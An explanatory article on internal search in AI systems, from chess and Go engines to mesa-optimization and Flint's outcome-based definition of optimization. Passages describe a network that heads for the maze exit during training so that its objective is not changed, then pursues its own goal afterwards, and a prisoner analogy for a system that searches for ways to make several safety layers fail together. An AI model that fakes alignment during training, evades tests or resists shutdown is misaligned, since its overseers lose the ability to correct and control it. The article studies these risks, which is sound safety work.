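# Internal search that fails to produce robust outcomes in the world

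## How a program searches for a move or a plan

A program searches by generating candidate moves or plans, scoring each against an objective (the standard for ranking them), and selecting the one with the best score. Chess engines choose moves this way, and navigation software chooses routes. This process is called internal search because it runs inside the system before the system acts.

AI safety researchers are interested in internal search because a capable system that searches for ways to reach an objective might also find ways around the people who oversee it. Stockfish, a free and open-source chess engine, searches for moves better than any person does, but nobody fears that it will stop its user from closing the program. It is stronger than any human player even on old or cheap hardware, and on the best hardware its version 18 can examine more than 500 million positions a second.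 The next version gained up to 44 points on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A 44-point gap means taking about 56% of the points against the older version.

### States, actions and models

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In chess it covers where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few records such as the right to castle. An action is a choice open in that state, here a legal move. A model is the searcher's description of what follows from each action. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, write the chess model as one line:

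next position = f(position, own move, opponent's reply)

The rules of chess define f, so the model predicts exactly how each move changes the board. The model covers only the game and does not include the computer, the user or the power switch. A delivery robot has no rulebook to define f, so its model comes from engineers or from data and may be misspecified, meaning wrong in ways that matter.

A game tree has a branch for every legal move from the present position, then a branch for every reply, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Picking the right move would be routine with the whole tree in hand, but the tree is far too large. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47. Visiting them all at a billionth of a second each would take about 3 × 10^30 years.

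The tree grows quickly with depth. If each position offers w moves and the search looks d moves ahead, there are w^d positions at the last level. Chess has about 35 moves per position in the middle game, so looking six moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means 1.8 billion positions, and eight means 2.3 trillion. At 500 million positions a second, a program that skipped none would need about four seconds to look six moves ahead and an hour and a quarter to look eight.

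In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed that a chess program look only a few moves ahead and score the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a fast estimate of how good a position is. The program then passes these scores back up the tree to choose its next move. Gundawar and colleagues note that all major chess programs still use this principle.

The classic evaluation function is a weighted sum:

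h(s) = c₁ × f₁(s) + c₂ × f₂(s) + … + cₙ × fₙ(s)

Each f measures one feature of the position s, such as which side has more and better pieces or how safe the king is, and each c is the weight given to that feature. The evaluation only estimates how well a position serves the objective, which in chess is the result of the game, so a program can pick the move with the highest evaluation and still lose.

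### A tree with four endings

The smallest useful example has two moves, A and B, and two possible replies to each. Higher numbers are better for the program.

| Move | Evaluation right after the move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

A program that makes one move in its model and then evaluates will compare 4 with 6 and play B. If it looks one reply further, it has four positions to evaluate, and it needs an assumption about how the opponent chooses among them. The usual assumption is that the opponent picks whatever is worst for the program. Move A is then worth 3 and move B is worth 1, so the program plays A. The procedure is called minimax, since it alternates between the minimum (the opponent's choice) and the maximum (the program's own):

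value = max( min(3, 5), min(9, 1) ) = max(3, 1) = 3

Plaat gives a general reason why the quick evaluation went wrong about B. An evaluation function assesses a position as it stands and does not account for imminent captures and other tactics. For example, B might win a pawn with the queen, and the second reply might then take the queen. The evaluation counts the extra pawn, but only look-ahead, the use of information about future moves to choose the present one, reveals the loss of the queen.

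The answer also depends on the assumption about the opponent. Against someone who replies at random, A is worth 4 on average and B is worth 5, so B becomes the right move. The minimax model includes the opponent's behavior, and the search cannot check whether that part of the model is accurate.

A program does not have to examine every branch. Suppose the search has already found that A is worth 3, and the first reply it tries against B is the one worth 1. B is then worth at most 1, so the search skips the other reply. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the answer. In the best case, where the search tries the strongest moves first, pruning cuts a million positions to about a thousand, which lets a program look twice as far ahead in the same time.

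### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta made chess programs strong and did little for Go. A Go position offers around 200 moves, and nobody found a quick evaluation that worked. In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on the branches that have gone well so far. It repeats four steps, often thousands of times per move:

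1. Select. Start at the present position and walk down the tree already built, at each point taking the move that a selection rule ranks highest, until the walk leaves the tree.
2. Expand. Add the new position to the tree.
3. Play out. Finish the game from there with random moves and note who won.
4. Back up. Carry the result back along the path, updating for every position on it the number of visits and the number of wins.

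The result of one random game is almost useless for judging a position, but the average result of many gives a usable estimate. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

The modern version replaces the random games with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which feeds each new position to a network with two outputs. The policy gives every move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are good, and steers the selection in step 1. The value is a single number, a forecast of the game's result, and replaces the playout in step 3.

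KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, shows how the two combine. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which describes it, the search gives each move c the score

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

and follows the move with the highest score. V(c) is the average value found so far below that move, P(c) is the policy's probability for it, N(c) is the number of visits it has received and N is the number that all the moves together have received. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy likes and the search has so far neglected.

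Suppose the search has made 100 visits, 79 to move A with an average value of 0.52 and 21 to move B with an average of 0.45, and the policy gave A 0.6 and B 0.4. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.65, so the next visit goes to B even though its average value is lower. If the policy had instead given A 0.98 and B 0.02, A's score would be 0.65 and B's 0.46, so the next visit would go to A. The search can therefore leave a good move almost unexamined if the policy rates it near zero. Partly for this reason, KataGo's training adds random noise to the policy at the top of the tree, so that the search sometimes finds good moves that the policy rated low.

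The program trains by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its value is closer to the actual result and its policy is closer to the moves the search selected. The improved network then guides a better search, which gives the network better moves to train on. AlphaZero learned chess this way from the rules alone and lost none of its 100 games against the Stockfish of the time. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

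### Search that programmers wrote and search that training produced

People wrote the search in all these programs. Stockfish now has a network too, but *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers' announcement of the change, describes the network as assigning a value to a position, which the hand-written alpha-beta search then uses to find the move. KataGo's network has a larger role, since its policy and value both guide the search, but the tree, the visit counts and the selection rule are ordinary code. Anyone can read that code, see what the search scores and change how long it runs.

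The network on its own is harder to interpret. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's policy network plays at the level of top professionals even without tree search. The network may rely on a great many pattern-based rules of thumb, or training may have given it something like an internal search that nobody wrote as code.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela Chess Zero, an engine built like AlphaZero. They removed the programmed search and studied the policy network alone, which reads a position once and outputs move probabilities. They tested it on puzzles that each had a single winning move and a known best continuation. On each puzzle, they replaced the network's internal activity for one square with activity from a slightly altered position,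 and measured how far the network's probability for the correct move fell.

The square where the player's move after next would land mattered far more than almost any other. Overwriting the network's activity for that square at one middle layer cut the odds of the correct move by an average amount that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. A simple classifier could also predict the move after next from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. So the network uses information about future moves. How often it does so is less clear, because the test used only hard puzzles, the 22,500 out of 900,000 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The results are evidence for look-ahead but weaker evidence for a full search, which would compare several continuations instead of representing one good one. A follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), found that other parts of the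 network can override the look-ahead.

A stronger case for learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or explicit model of the game. They counted its behavior as planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them.

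Simple classifiers could read from the network whether it was going to push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, these readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first built a short route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, which resembles a known search method. The researchers saw these patterns in individual examples, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which they altered the plan inside the network and the network carried out the altered plan.

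Search by language models can fall somewhere between programmed and hidden search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model on games written as text. In one set-up, an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search called on the model for moves and values. In another, the model wrote out a tree of possible continuations and then its choice. As with hidden search, the model learned to do this in training, but anyone can read the tree. The researchers use "internal search" only for the written tree, while here the term covers any such search, wherever it runs.

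### Why it matters whether a network searches

When training produces a search, nobody chooses its objective, as people do when they write the search themselves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) focuses on this problem. It defines an optimizer by its internal search, while others define one by the outcomes a system secures. Training keeps whatever scores well during training. If it keeps a network that runs its own search, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, the objective of that search may have matched the intended one only on the training examples. In a new situation, the network could then competently pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about objectives and search procedures that carry over to the real world, though they acknowledge in a footnote that they do not know whether search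 is necessary or sufficient for the danger.

A network's behaviour may not show whether it searches, since a large enough stock of rules of thumb can look like planning. Behavioural tests are also not a safe guide to whether a network is dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, argues that such tests can miss a model that behaves well in training while its aims differ from those its developers intended. This is why there is interest in interpretability audits, which inspect a network's internal workings to judge whether it is safe, although the survey leaves open whether today's methods are good enough. An auditor might well look for search and find it. The auditor would still need to know how much that finding reveals about the system's power to bring about the same outcome in the world even when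 circumstances change or people interfere, and what else to learn about the search before calling it dangerous or harmless.

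## The case for treating internal search as the marker of danger

Hubinger and colleagues made the best-known case for worrying about search inside a network. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies, guided by an objective that it explicitly represents. The definition does not depend on how much the system achieves.

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was its designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold the water in. Image classifiers generally resemble the cap. Training has tuned them to make few errors, but they do not run a search when they label a picture.

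Training is also a search. It repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes, to raise its score on an objective that programmers chose, called the base objective. If the resulting network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective its search uses is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer sits one level below the training process. The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent hidden within it.

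### From search to competent failure

The argument has five steps:

1. Search adapts to new situations, because it works out what to do in each one.
2. Varied tasks reward this, so training on them may produce a network that searches.
3. The network keeps pursuing its objective in situations that training never covered.
4. That objective may differ from the one its developers intended.
5. If so, the network fails competently, using all its skill to bring about the wrong thing.

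Rules of thumb have to be in place before the situation arises. That is no problem in tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules give perfect play and training has no need to produce a search. In a more varied environment the rules have to cover far more cases, and Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to show why search then becomes attractive. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates still under consideration, so ten bits pick out about one candidate in a thousand. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each needing its own way of acting. It can spend them all on tuning rules, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation. Each situation then receives

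(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and building a search takes 600 of them but provides 20 bits in every kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone get 100 bits for each, while the search plus tuning with the remaining 400 bits gives 20 + 40 = 60, so rules do better. With 100 kinds, rules get 10 bits for each, while the search plus tuning gives 20 + 4 = 24, so the search does better. The two are equal at 30 kinds.

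Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The model also appeared online in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where one reader questioned the assumption that every situation needs its own way of acting, since the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single way of predicting text.

Training might also lead to search if it favors short solutions. Directions through one long maze have to list every turn, but a procedure for solving any maze can be short. Training on a single maze might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze, though *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes this argument.

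Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example, noting that the best programs for chess and Go rely on hand-written search because tuned rules of thumb alone do not scale to games with so many branches. They think an ordinary network that learned to play chess well without hand-written search would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally, "producing a mesa-optimizer". Jenner and colleagues later found look-ahead in Leela's network, which is a step toward such a search. So a network that searches for chess moves counts as a mesa-optimizer even if it never affects anything beyond the board.

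The third step is that after training, the base objective no longer influences what the network does, but the mesa-objective still does, because the network computes each action from it. In an unfamiliar situation, where a rule of thumb may not fit, a search can find a new action that serves the same objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, though only as an illustration, and they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people can plan, so they do things that evolution never selected for directly, such as building computers, and some decide not to have children.

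But as a reader of Hubinger and colleagues pointed out, search carries over to a new situation only if the searcher can tell what its options are, what would follow from each, and how good those results would be. AlphaZero can rely on the rules of the game, but a network in the open world has to learn all this and may learn it badly.

### How training can produce the wrong objective

Hubinger and colleagues express the relation between the two objectives in two lines, which assume that the network is perfect at pursuing its mesa-objective:

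θ* = the θ that maximizes the average of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the π that maximizes the average of O_mesa(π | θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy, meaning a complete way of acting. Training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. The network's policy is the one that scores best on the mesa-objective, O_mesa. O_mesa appears only in the second line, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior score equally in training.

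In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The developers want light. A network that maximizes light and a network that maximizes button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues reason that many wrong objectives usually fit the training data as well as the right one, and conclude that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have a wrong one. The number of wrong objectives doesn't establish this, though, because training may find some objectives much more easily than others. The paper also argues that wrong objectives are often simpler. For example, a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing a toe without working out how the injury might affect the child's chances of reproducing twenty years later.

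Hubinger described the resulting failure in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Developers train a network on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network might get lost and achieve nothing in particular, or it might reach the exit. It might also find its way efficiently to the arrow, in which case it has kept its skill at solving mazes but applies it to the wrong goal. Developers could not have seen this coming from its behavior on the small mazes, because the arrow was always at the exit.

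Wrong objectives can do more damage outside a maze. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well in training, but later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil, which a broken-down robot would not have done.

They also imagine a robot whose objective is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence, and whose model of the world wrongly treats cleaned-up dirt as destroyed. This robot is useful only because of its mistake. If its model improves, it will stop cleaning and look for a way to actually reduce the amount of stuff. On this view, a search that fails to achieve its objective is not reassuring, since the failure may be what keeps the system safe.

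The most worrying case in the paper is a network whose search takes training into account. Hubinger explained on AXRP that a network that aims for green arrows might work out that training will change its objective if it goes to the arrow now. It would then go to the exit until training ended and pursue arrows afterwards. This requires much more than search, because the network also has to know that it is in training and care about what happens later.

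### Why the definition depends on inner structure

One could instead infer a system's objective from its behavior, but this can be done for anything. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap perfectly maximizes the objective "behave like a bottle cap", which is true but uninformative. They expect the inferred objective to be more informative when the system actually selects its actions by searching.

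On AXRP, Hubinger preferred to define optimizers by mechanism because this lets researchers ask how likely training is to produce one, though he did not object to behavioral definitions as such. Two networks might act identically throughout training, one by searching and the other by following rules of thumb. They would score equally, so their scores could not explain why training produced one rather than the other. The explanation would have to lie in training's inductive biases, its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that perform equally well. A bias toward simple networks, for example, acts on their internal structure, so to predict its effect, researchers need to know what search looks like inside a network and how simple it is.

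Daniel Filan, the host, objected that training selects mostly on behavior and that researchers could say very little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed on both points but replied that no one can tell from behavior in training which network will go wrong later. Filan also asked why developers could not train on the situations they expect the network to face. Hubinger answered that the world keeps changing, if only because the date advances, so every new input tests how the network generalizes. Further training can correct a mistake afterwards, but that is little help if people cannot recover from the mistake.

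The definition is harder to apply than the bottle cap example suggests. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that the limited tools for inspecting networks would make it hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer.

### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

People can mean three different things when they call search a marker of danger:

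- Search is necessary: a system that does not search cannot be dangerous in this way.
- Search is sufficient: every system that searches is dangerous.
- Search is evidence: finding it should raise one's estimate of the danger.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that consistently push toward an unsafe objective. Their working assumption, which they consider reasonable but say needs further work, is that search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective. They do not assert that search is necessary or sufficient for danger. Even if their assumption is right, search is not sufficient, because a coherent objective can be harmless. Their five-step argument supports the claim that search is evidence of danger. The strength of that evidence depends on how often harmless systems also search, and chess programs do so all the time.

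The necessity claim is the easiest of the three to attack. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile, which may track its target with a simple model and steer by formulas, without searching. If so, it has no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense, yet it can still hit the wrong target. The AI researcher Alex Flint's definition of optimization, which is based on the outcomes a system brings about, does not require search either.

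People are a harder case, because Hubinger and colleagues use them as an example of mesa-optimizers. The forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that people do not meet the definition, since most human optimization is implicit. Its author added in the discussion that a brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives, after rules of thumb have already narrowed the options. Yet people can be dangerous. The author also described a small network in a game with chests and keys. The network only follows a rule of moving along the wall until a key comes into view and then heading for it, but an observer might conclude that it searches for ways to get more keys.

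The replies under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* defend different parts of the original view. One commenter thought the most worrying systems probably do search, at least as much as people do, but was unsure. A co-author of the 2019 paper was happy to drop the claim that such systems are optimizers and keep the claim that their goals generally differ from what training rewarded. This is a big concession, because competent failure remains possible but search is no longer treated as the way to recognize it.

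A commenter gave a better defense of search as evidence by comparing three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans to find one. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on an escape. A prison with five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, because all five would have to fail by chance. Bob can look for a plan that makes them fail together, so the risk he poses is much more like Alice's. By the same reasoning, search can make a network dangerous even if rules of thumb produce nearly everything it does. The comparison assumes that Bob's search is about escaping, since an hour a day spent on chess problems would not make him a greater risk.

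### Whether an optimizer needs one fixed objective

Language models exposed an ambiguity in the definition of an optimizer. GPT-4 will try to optimize more or less whatever a prompt asks it to, but it usually optimizes nothing without such a prompt. Readers of the paper have disagreed about whether that makes it an optimizer.

On the broad reading, GPT-4 is an optimizer whenever it searches for something that scores well. Supporters of this reading point to gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, which the paper counts as an optimizer even though it will work toward any suitable objective a programmer supplies. Humans also remain optimizers even though they spend part of the day doing other things.

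The narrow reading requires both a search method and a particular objective. Gradient descent in general is a function GD(f, o), where f is the network to improve and o is the objective. Each training run fixes o, and only this fixed version has a base objective. GPT-4 has no objective of its own that stays fixed across prompts, so on this reading it is not a mesa-optimizer, although it can carry out optimization when asked.

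The narrow reading fits the paper better. Hubinger and colleagues write that a mesa-optimizer's internal workings entirely determine its mesa-objective, and the third step of their argument depends on an objective that persists when the situation changes. If the prompt supplies the objective, a new situation may change it. The search could be just as capable, but the risk would depend much more on who writes the prompt and how the network interprets it.

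Another criticism is that the paper overlooks searches that are only one stage of a longer computation. Its examples mostly concern plans of action, and it tends to treat the search's objective as the objective of the whole network. But programs use search for many modest purposes, such as predicting the structure of a protein, and a language model might run a small search like this on the way to its next word. A reader of Hubinger and colleagues distinguished between a network that contains an optimizer and a network that is one. The reply was that a network that has learned to search might reuse that machinery for other purposes, including choosing its actions. That is possible, but finding the machinery does not show that the network uses it this way. The definition counts any "possible outputs" as candidates, so it can cover very modest searches, while the argument for danger depends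 on a search that decides what the network does.

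## The case for judging a system by the outcomes it secures

A definition of optimization based on inner structure includes many searches that change nothing outside the computer. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines optimization by what a system reliably brings about.

### Target states and disturbances

An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction. It keeps moving toward them when disturbed along the way. The system is everything physically involved, including both what does the optimizing and what is being optimized.

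A team of builders together with their materials is an optimizing system. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put up a new one, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. The target states are the arrangements that match the blueprint. The basin is far larger, since it includes every arrangement in which the builders are fit to work and the materials are usable. Billiard balls rolling around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they come to rest. Neither is a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

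Hubinger and colleagues say that a bottle cap does not optimize because it runs no search. Flint agrees that it does not optimize, but because the water starts inside the bottle and merely stays there, and a molecule that someone moves outside has no tendency to return. Flint's definition also differs from theirs on trees. A tree presumably runs no search, but Flint's definition counts it as an optimizing system because it grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling and can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down.

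Flint compares optimizing systems on three measures:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly, while a tree does not divide at all.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. A few changed memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else. No such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

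Robustness comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push unless a barrier stops it. A robot whose job is to return the ball to the bottom will also get it past the barrier. But the robot adds new weaknesses, because flipping a single bit in its code might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

### A search for the square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that computes √2 by gradient descent. It keeps a current estimate, x, and its objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

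(x² − 2)²

The quantity is zero when x² = 2. At each step the program calculates the slope of the curve at x, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves a little way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

At a first guess of 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. After about 1,300 steps the slope is almost zero, and the program stops at a value within a billionth of √2.

Now suppose someone changes the estimate to 10 in the middle of the run. The program still arrives at √2, without detecting or undoing the change, because each step depends only on the current estimate and not on how it was reached. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable they were using.

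Flint writes that the first guess can be any number whatsoever, but working through the printed code gives a smaller basin:

| Value written over the estimate | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 10 | The program converges to √2 |
| −1 | It converges to −√2 |
| 0 | The slope is zero, so it stops at 0 |
| 20 | It overshoots to −11.84, then converges to −√2 |
| 30 | It overshoots further at every step, and the estimate grows without limit |

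The overshooting grows out of control beyond about 22.4 in either direction. Whether −1 and 20 count as failures depends on the target states. If either square root is an acceptable target, the program has recovered from both.

The program is much more fragile when someone disturbs its code. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.001, the estimate goes from 1 to 5 and then to −455. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the formula for the slope makes the program converge to √3, so it is highly retargetable. If someone cuts the power, the program produces no answer, and nothing in it acts to restore the power.

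Flint describes even this example in physical terms. The target states are those in which certain memory cells in the computer hold the right number. Memory cells are part of the world, so the search does secure an outcome in the world, but that outcome is limited to the contents of 64 bits of memory.

The power supply raises a wider problem for the definition. Any sealed system eventually runs down, so strictly speaking nothing keeps moving toward its target forever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) addresses the same problem by tracking where the disorder goes, for instance into waste heat. Assuming a power source is harmless in physics, but in AI safety it would hide one of the most important disturbances, somebody switching the system off.

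### A chess computer under disturbance

Flint's test also works on a chess computer. Suppose the computer is playing a club player on a wooden board, and an assistant moves its pieces and types in the opponent's replies. The target states are those in which the computer has won.

| Disturbance | What the computer does | Does it still win? |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent plays an unexpected reply | Searches again from the new position | Yes |
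| The assistant plays a weak move in place of the computer's choice | Searches from the worse position | Usually, unless the move loses too much |
| The organizer cuts its thinking time from an hour to a minute | Looks fewer moves ahead | Almost certainly |
| Someone knocks a piece off the board | Continues from the position in its memory | Only if a person puts the piece back |
| The assistant walks away | Waits for the next move | No |
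| Someone pulls the plug | Stops | No |

A single yes or no would not capture how robustly a chess computer secures a win. The computer is extremely robust to disturbances within the game, depending on their size. It could start without its queen and still beat a beginner, but probably not a grandmaster. It has no tendency to correct disturbances that its model of the game leaves out. It is also easy to retarget, since reversing the sign of its scores would make the same search play to lose.

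The verdict also depends on what we include in the system. A human assistant who wants to finish the game will pick up the fallen piece and plug the computer back in. The person and computer together are therefore much more robust than the computer alone, but the extra robustness comes from the person.

A system's apparent optimizing power also depends on how one counts its possible starting states and measures disturbances. One reader of Flint's essay imagined a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If the variable can hold more values, there are more possible starting states but the target stays the same size, so the program seems to become a more powerful optimizer although its task is no harder. Another reader asked how to measure the size of a disturbance. Flicking a switch to turn off a highly capable AI system is a tiny physical change, and explaining its large effect requires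 already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing.

These difficulties are unresolved. According to *Defining optimization*, which describes one research group's work on the problem, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and even a good definition might not let people tell in practice whether a particular system qualifies.

### Why generalization counts in the definition's favor

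The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah welcomed Flint's definition because it covers generalization. Shah had argued earlier that any account of goal-directed behavior has to include what a system does in new circumstances as well as familiar ones. Flint's definition does this by requiring that the system still reach its target after something has pushed it off course.

Shah then applied the definition to AI programs. A program solves a task if adding it to an environment makes the two together an optimizing system for that task. The program performs better the faster that system reaches the target and the more disturbances the system can absorb, and it is more general the more kinds of task it can solve. The chess computer performs very well on one task but has almost no generality.

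Shah's argument for AI risk follows from these terms. People will want programs that solve more tasks and cope with more disturbances, which may include attempts to turn the program off. If the program's target also differs slightly from the one people wanted, they may be unable to correct it. The argument does not require the program to search. It also does not require a mesa-objective, which Shah considered an advantage.

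Shah saw that this account is too broad because it also covers accounting software, which keeps correct books when a person uses it, just as the chess computer wins with an assistant's help. Shah suggested fixing this by requiring the system to reach its target even when someone disturbs the person's behavior. The chess computer doesn't meet that requirement, because it can't win if the assistant walks away.

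The researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected in a review of the essay that Flint's definition covers too many dangers to be a guide to AI risk. It would include pandemics, since bacteria spread infection robustly, and runaway global warming. Kosoy thought the definition left out learning, which lets an agent steer many different environments toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Shah's measure of generality partly answers this objection, because a bacterium is robust at very few tasks and so would score low.

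### Internal and external optimization

Adam Shimi, who also works on AI safety, proposed keeping both ideas, calling search "internal optimization" and what Flint's optimizing systems do "external optimization". He initially thought internal optimization was a special case of external optimization. The square-root program supports this view, since its search reliably pushes the computer's memory toward a target.

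Another researcher replied that this works only if one moves the boundary of the system to the edge of the computer. If a search relies on a wrong model of the world, it may optimize nothing outside the computer. Shimi responded by asking whether the target states constrain anything outside the system that searches. Finding the square root of two doesn't, while winning at chess constrains the pieces on the board, but only as long as somebody moves them as the computer directs.

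Some optimization fits Flint's definition badly even inside a computer. A program can use algebra to find the lowest point of a simple curve in one calculation, so there is no running estimate to overwrite. Shimi thought that the program's initial state could serve as the starting point. The other researcher answered that Flint's definition requires the target states to lie within the larger set of starting states, and here the two sets might not overlap.

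### Situations that nobody can stage

The main objection to judging systems by outcomes is that people can test only the situations they can stage. It is safe to unplug a chess computer and watch what happens, but not to give a powerful AI model a real chance to seize control of a data center. A simulated chance may not produce the same behavior. If researchers understood how the model worked inside, they might be able to predict what it would do without running the test.

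In a discussion with Shimi, one commenter illustrated this with AlphaGo, another Go program whose network plays well even without tree search. It would be hard to tell from the moves alone whether the search was running, but knowing whether it was is very useful for predicting how the program will play in positions nobody has tried.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, defines them by search. One co-author defended this choice by arguing that a search keeps pursuing its objective when the input is unfamiliar, but had little confidence in the argument. The co-author added that a purely behavioral definition would be useful because behavior causes the harm, but the team had not managed to find one.

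The argument seems only half right in the case of the chess computer. After the piece falls off the board, the computer still selects moves that score well for a position that no longer exists. Someone who knows about the search can predict which moves it will select, but to predict the result of the game, they also have to know that the computer cannot see the board.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi answers the objection by arguing that people care about goals because of the behavior they lead to, including behavior in situations that have never come up. Looking inside a system matters because it is probably the only practical way to find out what that behavior would be. On this view, search is evidence about outcomes, and whether the system is dangerous depends on those outcomes.

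This is a good answer about what "dangerous" should mean, but testers could still miss a deceptive system, because it might not act on its goal until the tests are over. When a reader raised deception, Shimi replied that a deceptive system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, but was not sure that anyone could detect the deception.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) finds problems both with inferring goals from behavior and with looking for them in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026), however, proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilizes one.

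In some cases, a system's outcomes limit what could be going on inside it. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd with a guessing game. A computer secretly picks a random string of five binary digits, and a player enters another. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise, it outputs its own string. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible. The output's uncertainty, or entropy, is 5 bits if the player has no effect and 0 if the output is always the same. A player who can't see the computer's string can reduce the entropy to 4.94 bits at best, while a player who sees the whole string can match it every time and reduce the entropy to 0.

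The theorem sets a limit on any such reduction:

reduction in uncertainty ≤ best blind reduction + information about the starting state

The best blind reduction is the most uncertainty that a player who sees nothing could remove, given whichever way of picking the secret string helps most. In this game it is 1 bit. A player who gets 00000 every time has removed 5 bits, so must have at least 4 bits of information about the string. An observer can work this out without looking inside the player.

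But a system can use information without searching. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about the sound outside. Noise-cancelling headphones do better because they pick up the incoming sound and produce an inverted copy of it, which they can do without comparing alternatives.

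## The case for asking what the search is about

A third view accepts that search matters but holds that its danger depends on its scope and on what the system does with the result. The scope of a search is the set of states and effects that it can represent and score. On this view, an auditor who finds a search inside a network still has to learn whether its candidates are chess moves, words or ways of changing the world, and whether the system acts on the winning candidate or only uses it in a later calculation.

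### Selection and control

Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who wrote *Selection vs Control* in 2019 in response to Hubinger and colleagues. Demski argued that people use the word "optimization" for two very different activities.

Selection means trying many options and keeping the best. For example, an engineer's program might test and score ten thousand antenna designs in a simulator. Trying one design does not make another any worse, and only the final choice counts.

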